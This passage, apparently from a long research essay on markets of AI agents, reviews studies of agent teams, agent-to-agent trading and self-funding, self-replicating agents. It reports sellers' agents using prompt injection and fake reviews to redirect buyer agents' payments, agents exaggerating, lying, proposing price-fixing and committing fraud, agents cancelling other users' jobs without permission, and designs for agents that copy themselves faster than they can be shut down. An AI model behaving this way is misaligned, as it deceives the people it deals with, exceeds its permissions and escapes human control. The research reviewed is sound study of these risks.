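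A truly narrow agent would be harder to manipulate. An ordinary vending machine only accepts money for the items in it, so customers can't talk it into an illegal onion contract or convince it that Mihir is in charge. Claudius could understand almost any request, which let it take unusual orders but also gave customers many ways to manipulate it. A provider could reduce the risk by offering a short list of services at fixed prices, but would then have to turn away the varied orders that make the agent worth hiring.

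Broad models also seem to improve at many kinds of work together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. It found that AI's abilities mostly rise gradually across a wide range of work, with little evidence of sudden jumps in small groups of tasks. If this continues, the model that makes a bookkeeping agent reliable enough to work alone will probably be close to doing many other office jobs too.

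## Experiments comparing teams of limited agents with one capable agent

For a market of narrow agents to work without a general one, agents that can each do only part of a job must be able to finish it together. Researchers test this by giving the same task to a team and to a single agent. The results are easy to misread because ten agents usually use far more computing power than one, and a single agent might do as well if given ten times as long or ten attempts.

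### How Economy of Minds works

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a small economy of agents that can each do only part of a task. All the agents run on the same language model but have different instructions, which tell them when to activate and what to do. On maths problems, a planner proposes the next step, an executor carries it out and a verifier checks it. Each agent has a fixed bid and some wealth.

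At every step, the agents that have woken up bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, then does its part of the work. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays "the house", which keeps the money. The agent that acts last collects the reward if the task succeeds.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 units, every agent starts with 10, and each pays a rent of 1 unit per problem. Two planners become active and bid 2 and 1.5. The higher bidder wins and writes a plan. An executor then wins with a bid of 4, which goes to the planner, and a verifier wins with a bid of 6, which goes to the executor. The verifier approves and submits the answer.

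| | Pays | Receives | Change after rent if the answer is right | Change after rent if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 4 from the executor | +1 | +1 |
| Executor | 4 to the planner | 6 from the verifier | +1 | +1 |
| Verifier | 6 to the executor | 10 if the answer is right | +3 | −7 |

At first, only the verifier loses wealth when an answer is wrong. After two wrong answers in a row, its wealth is −4 and the system removes it as bankrupt. If its replacement doesn't wake up for bad work, the executor can't sell that work and loses 5 units each time. The penalty gradually reaches the agent that made the mistake, without anyone identifying that agent for the system.

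The system replaces each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions are either a variation on the richest agent's or a corrected version of a failed agent's. It permanently sets the new agent's bid slightly above its rivals' bids, which guarantees the agent one trial. Qi and colleagues also tested bids tied to wealth and bids chosen by the model, but fixed bids worked best. Rent removes agents that are rarely useful, much as programs in Miller and Drexler's software market lost their space in memory if no one would pay for them.

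Payments stop when training ends, and the auction then only determines which agent acts next. The economy is therefore a way to train a team, and its agents never have to earn their computing costs from customers.

### What the economy achieved

Qi and colleagues compared these teams with "complete" agents, which can use every tool and attempt the whole task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the team's agents ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each could write only 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments) at a time, too few for a long solution.

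| Test | Economy, average | Economy, best | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average, 5.0% best |

The MATH team started at 15.9%, so training helped a great deal. But only its best result beat the complete agent, and its average was eight points lower. The complete agent's 51.9% is an officially published score that Qi and colleagues did not measure under their own conditions, and comparing the team's best run with that single figure favours the team.

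The other two tests had only 20 questions each. In financial research, the economy's average lead was 7.5 percentage points, or one and a half questions. In scientific research, its best result was four correct answers against one. The economy also did better at designing settings for an AI chip, where energy use multiplied by running time averaged about 9% lower than with a complete agent.

The auctions may not explain much of this. In financial research, removing them lowered the average from 52.5% to 48.0%, a loss of less than one question. The average fell to 26.0% when the system stopped correcting the instructions of failed agents. Learning from failure seems to have mattered much more than bidding, and a single agent can learn from failure too.

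Each agent was also limited in its role, tools or output length, but not narrow in its abilities, since the same model ran both the planner and the verifier. The experiment is good evidence that restricted agents can perform much better together than any of them does alone, but weak evidence about agents that can do only one kind of work.

### Why the generalist did not take over

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over the economy. In financial research, each specialist had one of four tools, such as a search of company filings, and they added an agent with all four. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh task, then fell back to one, while the specialists in company filings and those in web search each grew to between five and eight agents.

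Their explanation is that the generalist's instructions became a long list of cautions about every kind of mistake, while the filings specialist learned a few precise checks, such as whether it had the right company, type of filing and financial year. This is a plausible advantage of specialising. Clothius, the agent that sold only branded goods in Anthropic's shop, had a similar success.

However, the generalist had more tools than the specialists but was no more intelligent. A company choosing between a frontier model and a cheap specialist faces a different choice, because the frontier model may reason better and cost more to run. The experiment also charged every agent the same rent, whatever its computing cost.

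In scientific research tasks, the economy moved some way towards a single capable agent. One early success took ten steps and used all five roles, with a verifier repeatedly checking the executor's work. Over time, the executor's instructions came to include checks on its own work. In a later task, a planner, an executor and an agent that wrote the answer got full marks in three steps. The population still included verifiers, but none of them became active. Some late tasks still needed ten steps, so the other roles still had some use, but the economy had rewarded an agent for taking over other agents' work.

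### Earlier evidence against teams

Teams have done much worse in other experiments. Cemri and colleagues (2025), cited by Imas and colleagues, found that teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks in a set of benchmark workflows. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over and did not check results properly. These failure rates do not show whether a single agent would have done better on the same tasks.

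Kim and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 controlled configurations. Adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on sequential planning, where each step depends on the previous one. Teams without coordination amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. Closing a client's monthly accounts is partly sequential, since an invoice in the wrong category affects the later tax calculation.

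According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Kim and colleagues also found that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. If that continues, each new general model will weaken the case for assembling a team.

Single agents also do well when researchers account for the computing used. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that compared one agent with five team designs on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With equal computing, the single agent was almost always the best or tied for best. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only matched the single agent's score of 73.9%.

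Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance (Ord, 2026, as reported by Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 475*). Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so together they could finish in half the time at twice the cost.

Economists describe such losses with an exponent, λ. A team of *n* agents works about as fast as *n*^λ agents would if none of their effort overlapped. If four agents take half as long as one, λ is 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites Ord's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, ten agents do the work of three to five, and 100 do the work of 10 to 25.

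### What newer models change

Developers mostly trained earlier models to work alone. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that messages from other agents used to disrupt the models' work, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages.

Teams of newer models often score higher than a single agent, though usually at a higher cost. The AI company Cohere asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild 200 programs that it could run but whose code it could not read. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that a single agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average and a team 61.8%. With more detailed instructions, the single agent passed 57.7% and the team 63.1%. The teams cost four to seven times as much. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents for two models, each at two levels of reasoning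 effort, and found a less consistent benefit. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, and the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much.

Large teams face steep diminishing returns. In *Agensh* (2026), going from one agent to 128 raised the average score on five software tasks from 19.3% to 28.8% in the same six hours. On one of the tasks, going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only four points.

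The best evidence for teams comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which compared ten teams of ten agents with 100 agents working alone and counted only the best result from each side. The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks. On one task, formalising a piece of mathematics, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The number of attempts is unlikely to explain this gap, since the lone agents had more. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, so teams may need to stay small to work well.

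OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is weaker evidence because about 10,000 agents worked on it at once and nobody tried a single agent for comparison. Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to teamwork. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam similarly concludes that extra agents help more with working faster than with solving harder problems.

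These newer tests give less reason for pessimism than the earlier ones, but nearly all the teams consisted of copies of one capable model. Cohere did test a team with weaker workers, in which Sol led and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did the research. It scored 60.5%, compared with 57.7% for Sol alone and 63.6% for a team made up entirely of Sol agents. The mixed team achieved almost half of the all-Sol team's improvement over Sol alone, for about 14% of the extra cost. Limited agents can therefore be good value, but this team still relied on a strong model to lead it and write the code.

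### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team can also end up with different priorities from a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked five Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

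The researchers compared a single coding agent with a team of nine agents. The team's manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, and the coders could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

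The pattern was different in a second task, where the models built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. Stronger models therefore don't reliably solve the problem, and an owner can't predict a team's behaviour by testing one agent.

The two goals conflicted, so software that missed more sepsis cases generally cost less to use. The teams had made a different trade-off between money and safety, often without any agent deliberately choosing it, so the gap does not mean that they were worse programmers.

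Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They used a model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news recommender.

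Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any module, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked best on the recommender, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

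A safety lead can change every module because all the agents have the same owner. The bookkeeping agent has no such authority over a translator that belongs to another company. The two owners would have to agree in advance on who checks the result and who corrects it, which raises the transaction cost.

### When each agent has its own user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to market conditions by giving each user a separate agent. It compares these teams with one coordinator acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings where users share something scarce. Current models can easily handle each request by itself, so the differences mainly reflect coordination.

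In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. As the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which usually raised the group's score but meant that some users lost their work.

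Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams outperformed the coordinator with four or eight users, but not in the largest teams. In a second setting, programmers' agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. The agents did not need a leader if they knew the order of priority, though Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last change.

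The third setting was a fully booked clinic, where patients' agents had to arrange urgent appointments. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day to avoid moving someone's routine visit. Instructions that included a strict rule to book urgent patients the same day raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that an unclear rule can look like a failure of teamwork, but not that separate agents are better, because the coordinator might have improved with the same instructions.

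More communication did not always help either. Across the clinic runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents without direct messages could still read shared notes about each patient, which may have been enough.

In the fourth setting, personal assistants shared a group order or booking, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

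The results are discouraging for a market without rules, but they don't settle whether prices would help, because the agents could not buy part of the budget from each other. If they could, an agent with an urgent job could have outbid one with a trivial job, and the group would have needed less discussion. However, the agents that never acted would probably not have bid either.

### Which tasks divide well

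Work divides well when agents can do the parts separately and check each one. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents shared a task that covered two floors of a building, and each saw only its own floor. They met the targets for both floors in 19 runs, compared with 9 for a single agent and 16 for the best of six single agents. The team beat an agent with a wider view, but the limits were on what its members could see rather than on their abilities.

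Gathering information is often easier to split among agents than using it. In Cohere's tests, each extra research worker tried out another part of the program, so the leader learned more about what to build. Adding coders helped only up to four. Beyond that, each coder received a smaller fragment of the plan, and scores fell slightly. But on another benchmark that described the required program in detail, there was less to find out, and delegating the coding usually worked best.

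A team of agents can assemble a long proof from steps that its members can find, but it may never find a step that is beyond all of them. In *Danus* (2026), seven workers established 3,157 verified facts in five days, 664 of which supported the final theorem. The system checked every fact before storing it, so the workers could build on each other's work. But when a problem needed an idea that no single call to the model would propose, adding workers only produced more shallow results.

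Dividing work among agents goes badly when each step depends on judgments that are hard to pass on, or when a mistake goes unnoticed at a handover. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks they could solve alone. The models' pass rate fell from 97% to 81% when they took over from a weaker model that had cheated. The researchers also found that models of nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, so a buyer can't judge how well an agent will work with others from its individual scores alone.

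Bookkeeping is easy to divide by client. One client's invoices seldom affect another's accounts, so two copies of an agent can serve different clients and rarely need to communicate. Dividing the work for a single client is harder. Extracting figures from invoices suits a specialist agent because the result is easy to check. But deciding how to treat an unusual payment may depend on the contract, last year's return and something the client said months ago, so a specialist that sees only the payment will probably get it wrong.

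Most of the changes that fixed a failing team gave one agent an overview of the job or gave every agent clearer rules. Narrow agents can follow rules, but an agent with an overview has to understand each part well enough to notice when the whole job is going wrong. The overview role is therefore the hardest for a narrow agent to fill, and the one where a general model is most likely to remain worth its price.

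## Experiments in which agents buy and sell for people

When the bookkeeping agent hires a translator from another company, the two agents are no longer working as a team, so the translator's agent may charge too much or exaggerate what it can do. The bookkeeping agent has to search for a supplier, bargain over the price and notice when another agent is misleading it.

### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026), which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and disclosed the following April, had AI agents trade people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend and instructions based on the interview. The agents advertised, made offers and haggled on the company's messaging system. Once trading began, nobody could intervene, and the agents closed deals without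 consulting their owners.

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the owners later met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The agents had little information about their owners, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees exchanged books, measured this problem. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information, and that they traded well with the information they had.

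Project Deal is good evidence that agents can find each other, agree on prices and close deals that people then honour. But the participants were volunteers who worked together, spending money from their employer, so they had little reason to cheat.

### When one side has the better model

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, including the one whose deals counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know what distinguished the four markets.

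In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

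In the raw averages, Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 and Opus buyers $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model estimated from identical items, so much of it probably reflects which items the Haiku agents bought.

People did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost equally, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the sample is too small to show that people can't tell. In an ordinary market, people would see only one set of results and have even less chance of noticing.

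Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Project Swap also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, and the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's did.

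A cheap agent that negotiates poorly loses little money if it buys only cheap things. In Project Deal, the disadvantage to a buyer with a weaker agent was about 12% of the average price. On a forty-cent translation that would be about five cents, which may be less than the cost of having a frontier model negotiate. On a year's contract with a client, the same percentage would be a much larger sum, and the agent's owner might do better to set a fixed price.

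### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a harder search problem. In this simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, 100 customers' agents looked for suppliers among the agents of 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged some of the businesses, received offers and paid for one. At first it had no information about which businesses were suitable or what they charged, and the businesses did not know the customer's budget.

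The researchers measured each customer's gain as:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $10 on average, a customer who pays $9 for a suitable order gains $20 − $9 = $11. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

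When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents that had to search for themselves usually did worse. Those using the leading companies' models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, because they could ask about details that weren't on the menu.

Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is partly because agents rarely waited to compare offers. With a long list of results, an agent may contact more unsuitable businesses, and one of them may reply first. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and type of business. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter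 account of the study, gives rates of 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At such rates, a restaurant could gain more from replying quickly than from serving good food.

The researchers also tested dishonest businesses. Some invented customer reviews or claimed awards they had never won, and some warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in text that an agent would read to make it choose their business. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, prompt injection could redirect every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also influenced the small models.

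A cheap agent may lose more money to fraud than it saves on computing, unless it is so narrow that, like a vending machine, it can't read fraudulent claims.

These models are now old, and later studies are not strict repetitions because they used different markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the prices later agents proposed, even agents on the opposite side of the market. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers still strongly favour options that come first. Both results are less extreme than buying from whoever answers first, but they suggest the problem has not disappeared.

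### Sellers that exaggerate

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a problem much like buying a translation, in which an agent has to choose a service it can't examine. The services were real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. The researchers ran them all in advance to learn which could answer each of 360 questions per platform. Buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each question from short descriptions. Before each of 19 rounds, seller agents could rewrite their tools' descriptions, and their only goal was to be chosen more often.

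Sellers running on all five models tested advertised data that their tools usually didn't return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until nearly all of them looked alike. Buyers' success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% they would get by choosing at random. The best tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

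The buyers compared tools when the descriptions differed. They chose the first tool listed for 8% to 25% of questions, compared with the 10% expected by chance. After the Gemini sellers made the descriptions alike, that share rose to between 61% and 79%.

The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly once their instructions included a sentence asking them to claim only what their tools return. However, a seller's owner writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues also withheld sellers' names and past sales from buyers, so a useless tool could not get a bad reputation. They suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool has returned.

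Agents mislead each other in private messages too. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. Nobody had told the agents to behave this way, and they were more likely to do so when their stock was low or the other agent had done it first. The paper found no evidence that stronger models exploited weaker ones more, so a weaker agent's main disadvantage may be poor bargaining.

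Fraud is hardest to detect when the seller also decides what the buyer needs, as a mechanic does. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1. Over repeated rounds, the sellers' agents got away with widespread fraud because the buyers' agents paid attention mostly to price. Tax advice has the same problem, since clients usually can't judge how much of it they needed.

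### AI Agent Economics

In these experiments, researchers set up the market and assigned the agents their roles. In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang asked whether agents would start exchanging things without being told to.

One experiment consisted of 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. Each day there were three computer-security puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only the agent assigned a puzzle could earn its reward. The agents could send messages, elect a leader and transfer energy. In most worlds they had instructions to survive, but none about whether to trade, share or keep promises.

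In the 12 main worlds, agents transferred energy 86 times, and 34 of these transfers went to agents that could not otherwise cover the next day's charge. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans that the borrower at least partly repaid within a day, and eight trades of a vote for a puzzle. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election and gave all three puzzles to other agents. It later admitted breaking its promise.

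Transfers were small, averaging 1.6 units, about half of one day's fixed charge. The 72 agents in the main worlds earned 944 units from puzzles, but their daily charges and model calls came to about 3,800, so they could not support themselves. The average agent lasted only 11 of the 25 days.

The agents may have copied all of this from people, since their training data is full of loans, elections and broken promises. Zhang and Shang partly tested this by changing the wording and the rules separately. Removing the instruction to survive, or replacing political terms with neutral symbols, made little difference to transfers that kept other agents going. When running out of energy no longer had consequences, transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, although agents still competed for puzzles. In a trial world without paid work, agents exchanged messages but never transferred energy.

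This is good evidence that the agents responded to what energy could do for them, not just to words such as "survive" or "election". It doesn't rule out copying, because a model trained on text about people lending money would also have learned that they rarely lend to someone who doesn't need it. Imitation was clearer in Project Deal, where an agent arranging a day out with a dog said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

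A market could work well on customs that its agents learned from people. But an agent trained only on ledgers would not have learned them, so its developer would have to program them in, as Kasbah's designers did.

### A market with ratings and cheats

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), released in October, added ratings and agents told to cheat, both of which most of the earlier tests lacked. In its simulated second-hand market, 100 agents traded for 30 days, starting with items from real eBay listings, and could rate and report one another. The researchers then copied the market and ran each copy for another week, with a chosen model controlling 20 of the agents.

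The ordinary instructions told agents to sell only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. Even so, in 15% of the tested sellers' agreed deals, the platform recorded a completed sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. All five models sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers. Sales targets and deadlines increased these attempts from 71 to 107, but the number of deals also rose, so the rate increased only from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals.

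When the researchers told the 20 agents to exploit others, the share of bad sales rose to 33%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13% to 16%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things the agents had never owned.

Those profits depended on buyers being unable to detect the fraud. Inspecting an item in the simulator showed only the condition the seller had claimed, so Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every inspection had exposed the fraud and the buyer had refused the item. Average earnings were then $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with instructions to cheat, so cheating gained almost nothing. This is encouraging for goods that buyers can examine before paying, but less so for work they can't judge, such as a translation they can't read.

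Ratings alone may not keep sellers honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), Tang and colleagues simulated repeated trade in which buyers could see a seller's reputation but learned a product's quality only after buying it. They report that the sellers advertised low-quality products as high-quality.

### What each design can show

| Experiment | What was at stake | Lasting reputations | Agents built to exploit others |
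|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Real belongings and money from Anthropic | None | None |
| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated purchases | None | Businesses with manipulative descriptions |
| AI Agent Economics | Simulated energy | No ratings, but the same six agents met every day | None |
| *Toolflation* | Simulated purchases of real tools | None | None, though sellers competed to be chosen |
| BazaarBench | Simulated sales | Ratings, over 37 days | 20 of the 100 agents |

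Project Deal can show whether people accept the deals their agents make, because participants had to part with their belongings. Magentic Marketplace is better for finding out why agents do badly, because the researchers knew the best possible purchase for every customer. Zhang and Shang's worlds can show which conditions lead to exchange, but six agents are too few to show how a large market would behave.

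BazaarBench comes closest to an open market, but its losses were simulated, and it ran for only a week, which is a short time for a bad reputation to ruin a cheat. A real fraudster could also spend months looking for a weakness and then use it on thousands of agents at once. Wall Street Journal reporters testing an agent's shop got its entire stock for free, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). People trying to make a living from fraud would probably be more persistent.

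## Evidence on agents that copy themselves and pay their own costs

When the bookkeeping agent starts a second copy of itself in January, it first copies its program, which takes seconds. It then needs money to rent computers for the copy and an account that the computing company will accept. After that, the two agents have to earn enough from clients to cover both their costs. A market depends much more on these earnings than on copying, which is the focus of most news about self-replicating AI.

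### Copying needs no general ability

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine carries a written description of its parts. A constructor follows the description to build a new machine, and a copier then duplicates the description and puts the duplicate in the new machine. Because the copier doesn't interpret what it copies, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Von Neumann later designed such a machine on a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The machine has no knowledge of the world and can't learn.

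Malware has been copying itself for decades, as security expert Jamieson O'Reilly points out in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Computer worms, for example, are programs that spread from one machine to another. But worms run on stolen computing power, so their success is not evidence that a program could pay for its copies.

### Simple programs that buy their own copies

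*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a program that sells pictures to pay for copies of itself. It runs on Ethereum, a shared ledger that also runs programs for a fee, paid in a currency called Ether. Each agent draws a coloured, tree-like figure from its own set of "genes" and sells a certificate for it to anyone who pays more than the agent's minimum price. Once it has enough Ether, it creates a copy with slightly different genes, so agents with popular pictures leave more descendants. Programs on Ethereum can't start themselves, so the agent pays outsiders a little more than their costs to trigger it.

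The experiment had produced 225 agents when Masumori and colleagues described it. It ran on a test network, where the currency is worthless, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that people would spend real money on the pictures.

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) went further in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* by having a program rent its own computers. Their system, EternalSeedBox, is a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server has a Bitcoin wallet and applies a few rules every twelve hours. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest server in the fleet and lets its lease expire. If it has less than 30 days left, it extends the lease. If it can afford a new server and would still have about 90 days of rent in reserve, it rents one, installs its own software there and gives it 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

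Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the real software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace. Starting with €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 days, during which 268 servers started and 190 closed.

The fleet's income is the weak point, because the researchers supplied it. They hope users will pay to keep the fleet running, but the videos come from YouTube, where people can already watch them for free. The fleet is also less independent than it seems, because every server checks for new code once a minute and installs whatever it finds. Whoever writes that code therefore controls the whole fleet.

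Still, a program with a handful of rules can decide when to copy itself, rent a computer and pay the bill, so narrow agents should have no trouble with this part of the scenario. But programs this simple can't do the varied work for clients that would bring in the money.

### The self-sovereign agent

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could soon support themselves without human involvement. They describe three loops such an agent would need.

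In the earning loop, the agent does paid work, receives the money in a cryptocurrency wallet and spends it on its own running costs. Qu and colleagues write the condition for being self-funding over a given period as follows, where E[*R*] is the expected revenue and each *C* is a cost:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(payment fees) + *C*(failures)

The cost of failed attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent charges $2 for a job and spends $1.50 on each attempt. If it fails one attempt in four and clients pay only for successes, each success costs $1.50/0.75 = $2 on average, so the agent breaks even instead of earning 50 cents per job.

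In the replication loop, an agent that has saved enough money rents another computer and installs a copy of itself. The copy can then earn money and replicate too. The family of agents survives if new copies start faster than companies or governments shut down existing ones. In the adaptation loop, the agent changes its methods when prices or platform rules change. It tests each change first and reverses it if the results get worse.

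Qu and colleagues arrange these abilities in levels. A level 1 agent depends on a sponsor for money and computing. At level 2 it pays its own costs, but its hosting company can still stop it. It can replicate at level 3 and adapt at level 4. Businesses need not follow this order, since an owner can pay for a thousand copies of an agent that loses money, just as start-ups often fund other unprofitable products.

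They think the technical parts already exist. Software can control a wallet, some providers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency, and programs can install other programs. They are less confident about agents' ability to earn money. One agent they cite reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post before costs. Mistakes also accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that modifies itself may lose abilities.

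One of the obstacles they listed in April was agents' low scores on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, and those scores have since risen substantially. But they also complained that few tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't do so either.

They reply to sceptics that an agent only has to be profitable in one narrow field, perhaps only some of the time. This is a good argument for narrow agents, but it conflicts somewhat with the adaptation loop. If a new general model takes over translation, an agent that can only translate can't switch to another trade as a broader agent could.

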